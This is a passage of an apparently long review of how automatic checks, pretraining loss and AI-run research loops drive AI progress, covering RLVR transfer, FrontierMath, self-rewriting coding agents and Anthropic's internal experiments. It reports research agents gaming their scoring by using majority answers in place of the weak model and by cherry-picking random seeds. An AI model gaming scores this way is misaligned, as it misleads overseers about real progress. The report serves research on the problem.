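| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with an answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with a scoring model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation with a scoring model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, using the key for mathematics | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on math problems with an answer key produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that conversation training did, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain, so training on checkable tasks partly carries over to conversation. Some of this gain may come from the model learning to respond as an assistant, which a pretrained model has not yet learned and almost any training of this kind could help with. A scoring model improved conversation much more when the training prompts were open-ended.

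Skills carried over almost completely in the other direction. Conversation training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training with an answer key. The small difference is weak evidence that answer keys hardly matter, because random rewards have also produced large gains on this benchmark with an older Qwen model. None of the eight training set-ups in the main comparison used random rewards, so we can't tell from it how much of the mathematics gain came from accurate scoring. Mathematics training with the key did slightly better on the harder AIME problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% for conversation training.

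*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which a mixture of automatic checks and rubric rewards beat either alone. The advantage was less consistent for Yin and colleagues, whose mixture had the best MATH500 score but did clearly worse on AlpacaEval than conversation training alone.

### When the truth arrives late

Some tasks have a trustworthy check that takes too long to use in training. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. According to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

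Such a trial is expensive and slow, and it produces a result for only one drug. By the time the result arrives, developers will probably have replaced the model that proposed the drug, so the result will come too late to help much with training it. If the drug fails, the result may not show whether the cause was the molecule, the dose or the choice of patients.

Automated laboratories can reduce the cost of experiments and run many at once. But a laboratory that tested 1,000 candidates a day would need over 14 years to produce as many results as the 5.3 million that DeepSeek's first training run for R1 used. Robots also can't make cells grow or diseases progress faster. Researchers can use existing results to train a model that predicts the rest, then use its predictions as rewards. This makes each check fast, but the predictor is a learned scoring model that training can exploit. A molecule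 that does well in a dish of cells may also fail in patients.

Forecasting has a delay but almost no cost, and there is little disagreement if the question is precise. A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. This rule rewards forecasters for reporting their uncertainty honestly. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, while one who claims to be certain it will happen scores 0.30.

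AI forecasters have improved quickly despite the delay. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

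These results don't show that forecasting practice caused the improvement, since better general reasoning and better search could also explain it. Developers can give a model forecasting practice without waiting for new events to play out, by asking it about events that took place after its training data ends. They must ensure that neither the training data nor a web search reveals the outcome, or the model will score well by recalling the answer or looking it up.

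Drug developers also have records of past trials, but those records are much less useful for training. Researchers can score any forecast a model makes about a past election against the result, but a past drug trial directly tests only the drug its patients took.

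## Whether checkable tasks really improve faster

If AI's gains come from easy checks, models should improve faster at tasks that have such checks than at tasks that don't. This is hard to test because researchers have plenty of scores for checkable tasks and far fewer for the rest. Faster improvement on checkable tasks could also have other causes, such as the money companies spend on a subject or better pretraining.

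### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI with final answers that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Tier 4, the hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model solved 3 of its 48 problems (6.25%), according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

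| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | About 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Revised | 100% |

The scores for GPT-5 Pro through GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's posts *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Digital Applied (2026) gives Fable 5's score, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists the perfect score, from a run that Epoch AI started on 29 September 2026.

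The table mixes scores from two versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. All the models' scores then rose, while their ranking stayed much the same. Digital Applied takes this as a sign that the old answer key had marked correct answers wrong. But the revision explains only part of the rise since launch. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right at launch, the best model at the time would have solved only about 11% of the rest.

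Memorised answers don't explain the rise before the revision either. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

It is harder to say how much mathematical ability the rise represents. When Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combined several mathematics tests into one index, it used this formula:

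chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose every question on a test has the same a and b. If a is 3, a model's ability has to rise by 2.2 units to take its score from 6% to 98%. If a is 1, the same improvement takes the score from 6% to only 37%. Models can therefore seem to improve much faster in one subject than in another because the questions on its test separate models more sharply.

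AI systems can also score poorly on tasks that are easy to check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, and accepted only proofs or disproofs checked in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A proof checker is at least as reliable as an answer key, so the low score reflects how hard the problems are to solve.

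### Comparisons across subjects

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR first estimated that the horizon for software and research tasks doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an updated estimate of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

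In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for the same pattern in other domains, including science questions, computer use and self-driving. Results on individual benchmarks were noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. These domains differ more in subject than in how hard the work is to check. A multiple-choice science question has an answer key, and a program can often confirm that an agent has changed the right computer setting. The similar trends are therefore weak evidence about progress on essays or legal advice, which are harder to check.

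To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted curves to early data and checked which best predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: a general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

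All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check, which it didn't measure. It would like to add other subjects, but few benchmarks cover a long enough run of models.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It is also easy to check, since models write code for classification problems and a program scores the results. But the models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If that is why progress didn't speed up, an automatic check helps little until a company trains models with it. The evidence is limited, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

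The speed-up may also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for RLVR until it matched the amount they used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, that source of extra growth ends, and the lasting effect is to bring the longer trend forward by less than a year.

### Why hard-to-check work has fewer scores

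A benchmark has to grade every new model, often on hundreds of tasks, so its makers need a cheap grader. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's test, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easily verified. Harder benchmarks may still be limited to easily verified tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can evaluate, and notes that this keeps grading easy.

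The usual charts may therefore not show how fast AI is improving at hard-to-check work. When people grade such work, their mistakes make progress look slower than it is. Suppose graders misjudge 20% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good answers rises from 10% to 90%, the share graders accept rises only from 26% to 74%.

Pass-or-fail grading can also hide progress. In the research-reproduction task in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they were graded only on whether their work was usable, but a finer measure showed steady improvement years earlier.

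METR's study of software maintainers comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same code changes were both tested and judged by people. Test scores seemed to rise faster than maintainers' approval, but among leading models the difference could easily have been due to chance. Cognition's FrontierCode uses a standard closer to the maintainers', but it began in 2026, too recently to show a long trend.

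AI systems have matched professional forecasters, even though the outcome of a forecast can take months to be known. This is only partial evidence against the idea that slow checks hold AI back, because systems can practice on past events, whose outcomes are already known, which makes forecasts easier to check in training than in use.

### Attention, data and money

Andrej Karpathy, who credited RLVR with most of the progress of 2025, has since put verifiability beside three other factors. *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling*, a note on a talk Karpathy gave in 2026, gives the formula:

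capability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Training attention is the effort a company puts into building training tasks and tests for a subject. Data coverage is how well the pretraining text represents the subject. Economic value matters because companies choose subjects that customers will pay for.

The formula is a way of thinking and can't be literally true. If the factors multiplied, a model would have no ability in a subject with no verifier, but pretrained models can write fluent prose without one. The note's example of a gap in ability is a model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code but tells you to walk to the car wash to wash your car. That mistake is easy to spot, so difficulty of checking can't fully explain the gap. Perhaps no company had thought to train models on such questions.

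Programming does well on all four factors, so we can't tell from its rapid progress which of them mattered. A small scientific field with exact answers but few customers would be a more useful comparison. The note predicts that models will be competent in such a field without being outstanding, but it gives no measurements.

Adjusting for spending would not settle whether easy checking causes faster gains, because total spending looks the same whatever the reason for it. Companies may spend heavily on programming because tests make the training work, in which case the spending is part of how easy checking produces gains. They may also do so because programmers pay for the product, which would be a separate cause.

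### The case for better prediction

Pachocki's rival account is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. A model that predicts the next line of a proof well needs some grasp of what follows from the earlier lines, and one that predicts code well has to keep track of what the program does. If so, better prediction should help with everything people write about, whether or not anyone can check the answers.

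As evidence, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next piece of text.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
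|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

These small differences compound over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical passage of 100 pieces about 10 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

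Lower loss has also accompanied greater ability in Anthropic's models. In December 2026, the company published a loss curve that runs from its first Claude model to three unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the newest, from November, had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index.

The timing of the mathematical breakthroughs fits this account, since they came after the loss had fallen sharply. But nobody had predicted that they would appear at a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Models at that level had also received far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.

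Outsiders can confirm a breakthrough in mathematics within days, while an equally original idea about contract law might take years to win acceptance. The first visible breakthroughs would therefore probably be mathematical even if models had improved at everything. This makes the breakthroughs in mathematics, which has excellent verifiers, weaker evidence than they may seem that models improve faster at checkable tasks.

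### Higher scores at the same loss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Researchers can therefore look for models with similar losses but different abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of a general index that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks.

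| Model | Loss on OpenAI's data | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss changed by at most 0.002. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better prediction therefore can't explain these gains. Better prediction does seem to help, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher.

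Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record to 31%, so models were already improving quickly at mathematics before the loss began its steep fall.

These figures don't isolate the effect of automatic checks, because reasoning models also use more computing for each answer, and post-training includes imitation and learned scoring models. OpenAI finds that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss, so the loss doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning.

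The flat stretch may be partly a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, the total loss is 900. If a new method divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.0 per token. Without a correction, this increase would hide real improvement. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is safer because all three came after the change in tokens.

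Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two influences with 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form, where the loss is that of the pretrained model and the index is Epoch AI's:

index = constant + b × loss + 6.9 × years

At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, roughly half of the progress would have continued if pretraining had not improved.

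The estimate covers everything that changed over time apart from the loss, so it includes much more than verifiers. Ivanov also thinks it may not apply to the leading closed models. Because the index draws heavily on checkable benchmarks, the same calculation for legal or literary work might give a very different result.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Loss can fall suddenly even if pretraining research hasn't suddenly become more productive. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research to larger training runs all at once. The OpenAI executive Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks it should be the default explanation unless a better one is found.

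The loss fell by 0.14, from about 0.90 to 0.76. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, two years of delayed research would account for only 0.044 of that. But the earlier rate is an average that includes the stalled period, so it probably understates how much the research reduced the loss. For gw's backlog explanation to account for the whole drop, each year of delayed research would have to reduce the loss by 0.07, which is about three times the earlier rate and less than half the later one. That is plausible, particularly if larger training runs contributed part of the drop.

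If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as OpenAI runs out of delayed work, but if AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the rapid fall could continue. Anthropic's data could help distinguish between these explanations, because a similar bend in the loss curve at a company without a backlog would need another explanation. However, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and one sharp drop in November is not enough to establish a trend.

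The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code, and companies have been training recent models more heavily on code. Ivanov's result eases this worry a little, since it hardly changed when the test text was web pages instead of code. But Ivanov's result concerns different models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unused text to test on.

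### What each account predicts

The loss changed little from 2023 to late 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. The rival accounts therefore make different predictions for hard-to-check tasks in the two periods.

| Main source of gains | Hard-to-check tasks, 2023 to 2025 | Hard-to-check tasks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked rewards, with little carry-over to other tasks | Little progress | Little progress |
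| Checked rewards, with broad carry-over | Steady progress | Steady progress |
| Better prediction | Little progress | Fast progress |
| Each making the other more effective | Some progress | Fast progress, with checkable tasks still ahead |

Better prediction alone cannot explain the gains on checkable tasks before 2026, because it implies they would have been small. Slow progress on hard-to-check tasks up to 2025 would fit both better prediction and checked rewards that carry over little to other tasks. Scores from 2026 would be more informative. Experts could grade legal memos or short stories by GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing which model wrote them. If GPT-6.2 Astra did no better, the large fall in loss between the two models would have added little outside checkable subjects. If it did much better, better prediction and carry-over from its extra reinforcement learning would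 both be plausible causes.

There is good reason to expect pretraining and checked rewards to reinforce each other, because a model learns nothing through RLVR from a problem it never solves. If better pretraining raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts rises from 1.6% to 15%. The model can then learn from about nine times as many such problems. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to a new setting only when pretraining had included enough of that setting.

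Raschka adds a third component, the software around a model. In this account, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training makes it accessible, and the software lets the model apply it. How much further post-training could go without better pretraining is an open question. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

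If a lower loss and better post-training do reinforce each other, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Suppose a model scores 130 on an index, either improvement alone would raise it to 140, and both together raise it to 165. Each improvement adds 10 points on its own, and the other 15 come only from having both. In Ivanov's equation, a lower loss has the same effect whatever post-training follows, so the equation can't represent those 15 points.

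Researchers can't measure this overlap from trends over time either, because companies changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing used per answer during the same few years. A laboratory could measure it by taking an older and a newer pretrained model and giving one copy of each the same training with checked rewards. Experts would then grade all four versions, with and without that training, on work that no program can check.

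## Laboratory evidence on AI systems improving AI systems

AI researchers improve a system by repeatedly proposing a change, implementing it, measuring the result, and keeping the change if it helped. Language models now do much of the implementing and some of the proposing. If each improved system also carries out the next round, the loop becomes recursive self-improvement. The measuring step is the verifier, and it affects how fast the loop runs and whether the changes kept are real improvements.

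### How measuring limits the loop

Suppose one round takes ten hours, eight for proposing and implementing a change and two for measuring it. If AI does the eight hours' work ten times faster, the round takes 2.8 hours, so the loop runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI does that work instantly, the two hours of measuring remain, so the loop can't run more than five times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

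speed-up = 1 ÷ [c + (1 − c) ÷ s]

Here c is the share of the time that doesn't speed up (0.2 in the example) and s is the speed-up of everything else. A company can raise the limit by measuring faster or by measuring less often. If it could make the same progress with half as many measurements, the limit would rise from five to ten.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes such a bottleneck at the company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and human review had begun to hold up the work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It can't replace human review if it misses the other two-thirds.

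A noisy measurement can also make a loop keep changes that do nothing. If 80 versions of a coding agent each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks, the best version will probably score about 55% by luck. A loop that relied on this score would record a gain of about 15 percentage points even though the agent had not improved.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a programming test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps:

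1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes that stage. The most promising agents attempt 200 in all, which reduces the effect of luck.
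5. The system keeps the new agent if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

Keeping weaker agents paid off, because the line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it attempted, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it. Another made it attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. The second change uses more computing per task, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

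Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the loop was recursive. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents in the main run had become better at making further improvements.

The changes also worked with a newer language model. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the loop changed only the software around the model, not its weights, so the model's ability limited what the agent could do. A single run also took about two weeks.

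An agent that scores well on programming tasks isn't necessarily good at improving agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. This method credits changes that make later improvements easier, even if they don't raise the agent's own score.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that a long search with a fixed test stalls once the test can no longer distinguish between the best agents. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator as well as the agents. It keeps each evaluator fixed for a while so that scores stay comparable, then tests replacements on examples with known answers. If one is clearly better, the system adopts it and deletes the old evaluator's scores.

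One test of the new system was writing research papers, which no program can grade reliably. With a similar search budget, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers on average, compared with 21.8% for a system with a fixed evaluator. The reviewers disagreed so much that it is hard to say how much better the papers were. After a longer search, one reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%.

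The gains were smaller on mathematical proofs, where the grader was harder to exploit. The best system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system, but the hand-built system produced more proofs that earned full marks. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the known answers that keep the evaluator reliable also restrict it to qualities those answers can measure.

### Models that build their own training tasks

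RLVR needs problems that a model solves only some of the time, and a fixed set runs short of them as the model improves. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoEnv, a system in which a model writes small programs, called environments, that generate new problems and score the answers. The same model then trains on those problems.

One such program takes the numbers 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 and adds 8 and 13 without showing the model which numbers it picked. The model must then find a subset that adds up to 21. The program doesn't need to solve the problem, because it started from a solution. With 30 numbers there are over a billion subsets, but checking a proposed one still takes a single sum. In other environments, the program calculates the answer with a standard method, such as sorting a list, that is hard for a model to carry out reliably in words.

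A faulty environment would teach the model mistakes, so EvoEnv checks that each program accepts its own reference answer and rejects altered ones. The model then reviews the code three times, and a single negative review is enough to reject it. Finally, the model attempts eight sample problems, and EvoEnv admits the environment only if the model gets at least one right and at least one wrong. This check admits about 94% of environments whose problems the model solves 30% of the time, but only about 8% of those whose problems it solves 1% of the time.

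EvoEnv began with ten environments and accepted 840 new ones over 100 training steps. It raised the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on eight outside benchmarks from 72.4 to 74.8. Training on a fixed set of mathematics problems instead lowered the score to 64.8, and training on fixed hand-written environments lowered it to 69.2. In a run with a related model, the average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the problems kept getting harder, while accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%.

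These results show that a model can extend its own supply of checkable problems, at least for a while. Running the code gives it correct calculations that it couldn't reliably produce itself, so the limit on learning from its own judgments doesn't apply in the same way. But 100 steps are too few to show where progress levels off. The range of tasks was also narrow, with number theory appearing in 68% of the new environments. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) uses steadily harder environments to train agents that use a computer's command line, which is closer to ordinary software work. The method still depends on writing a program that can score the result.

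### Anthropic's internal experiments

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

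A clock and a fixed set of checks are nearly ideal verifiers for this task, so the comparison between models is informative. But the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading that figure as a speed-up of real training.

A second experiment was closer to open-ended research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The weak model judged which of two chat replies was better and made many mistakes. The strong model had to learn from those judgments without copying the mistakes. The score was:

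performance gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct judgments. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed their own experiments, but they had the researchers' code to build on and far more working hours. People had given each agent a different research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

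The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes exploited the scoring. In a version that involved judging solutions to mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer to each problem was often right, so they could score well without using the weak model. They also tried different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and picked those that happened to score well. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours.

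The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but a second method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up this trial poorly. Even so, success on small models was a poor predictor of success on a large one, which is a serious problem for a loop that relies on small trials to limit the resources spent on measurement.

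Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher's choice of direction had led the session off track. Anthropic gave models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest what to do next. A Claude judge, which was also given the rest of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

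Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than they do. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If ordinary research is a mixture of these two kinds of moment, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win more than half the time only if researchers went off track in more than two-thirds of the moments. The judge also had to guess how the models' suggestions would have worked out, since nobody had tried them. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement, because both models were tested on the same moments.

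It is harder to measure how much all this speeds up Anthropic's research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because software developers in METR's research overestimated how much AI helped them. Engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the number of lines doesn't show how useful the code is.

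### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Researchers often use "taste" to mean good judgement about which problems to study, which experiments to run and what the results mean. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two kinds of judgement using eight AI research tasks, such as choosing text for pretraining. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one powerful processor.

To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the tested model or human expert only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran every experiment. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

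The main measure is how much less computing a model needs to reach the same score. If the best expert attempt reached a score in 40 hours and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

Choosing experiments well can ease the measurement bottleneck by reducing the number of measurements a researcher needs. In the ten-hour example, cutting measurements by a factor of 2.3 would raise the loop's maximum speedup from 5 times to 11.5 times. This assumes that the advantage carries over to a company's real research, where experiments are much larger and many run at the same time.

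The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. The evidence for rapid acceleration is therefore more about how quickly models reach a given result than about how good their final results are.

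Every TasteVal task has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so it isn't clear how the models would compare with people who couldn't see it.

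The models mostly combined or adjusted known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive. But the experts were better at judging results. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

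### Can research judgement keep improving?

One view is that research judgement will hold back the use of AI to improve AI because it is hard to check. A model can learn to write faster code from millions of timed attempts, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research question was worth asking. *When AI builds itself* also offers the opposite view, that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

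A laboratory can check part of this judgement by asking a model to predict the result of an experiment the laboratory has already run. Scoring the prediction requires no further experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a simple guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models won't close 90% of that gap until October 2030, which is much slower progress than the three-month doubling suggests.

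There is no such record of right answers for choosing a worthwhile problem. Anthropic tried to build a test of this skill, TASTE, from researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Their first ratings matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic then had the raters discuss their scores, and kept only the comparisons the raters were confident about. It estimates that researchers agree with the final 92 labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, which could be luck with so few comparisons.

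In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. These tests show that models are currently weaker at choosing problems than at designing studies, but the tests are too new to show whether that weakness will last.

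Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if people always had to choose its direction, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions took 5% of the work and nothing else slowed research, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of up to 20-fold. But the computing power and time needed for large experiments would probably keep the speed-up below that.

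Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into an economic model of AI research to estimate whether the loop could sustain itself. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation. In the model, if AI runs the whole laboratory, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range of values for the benefit from better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A fairly small amount of remaining human work could therefore stop progress from sustaining itself.

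### Which parts of AI research are cheap to measure

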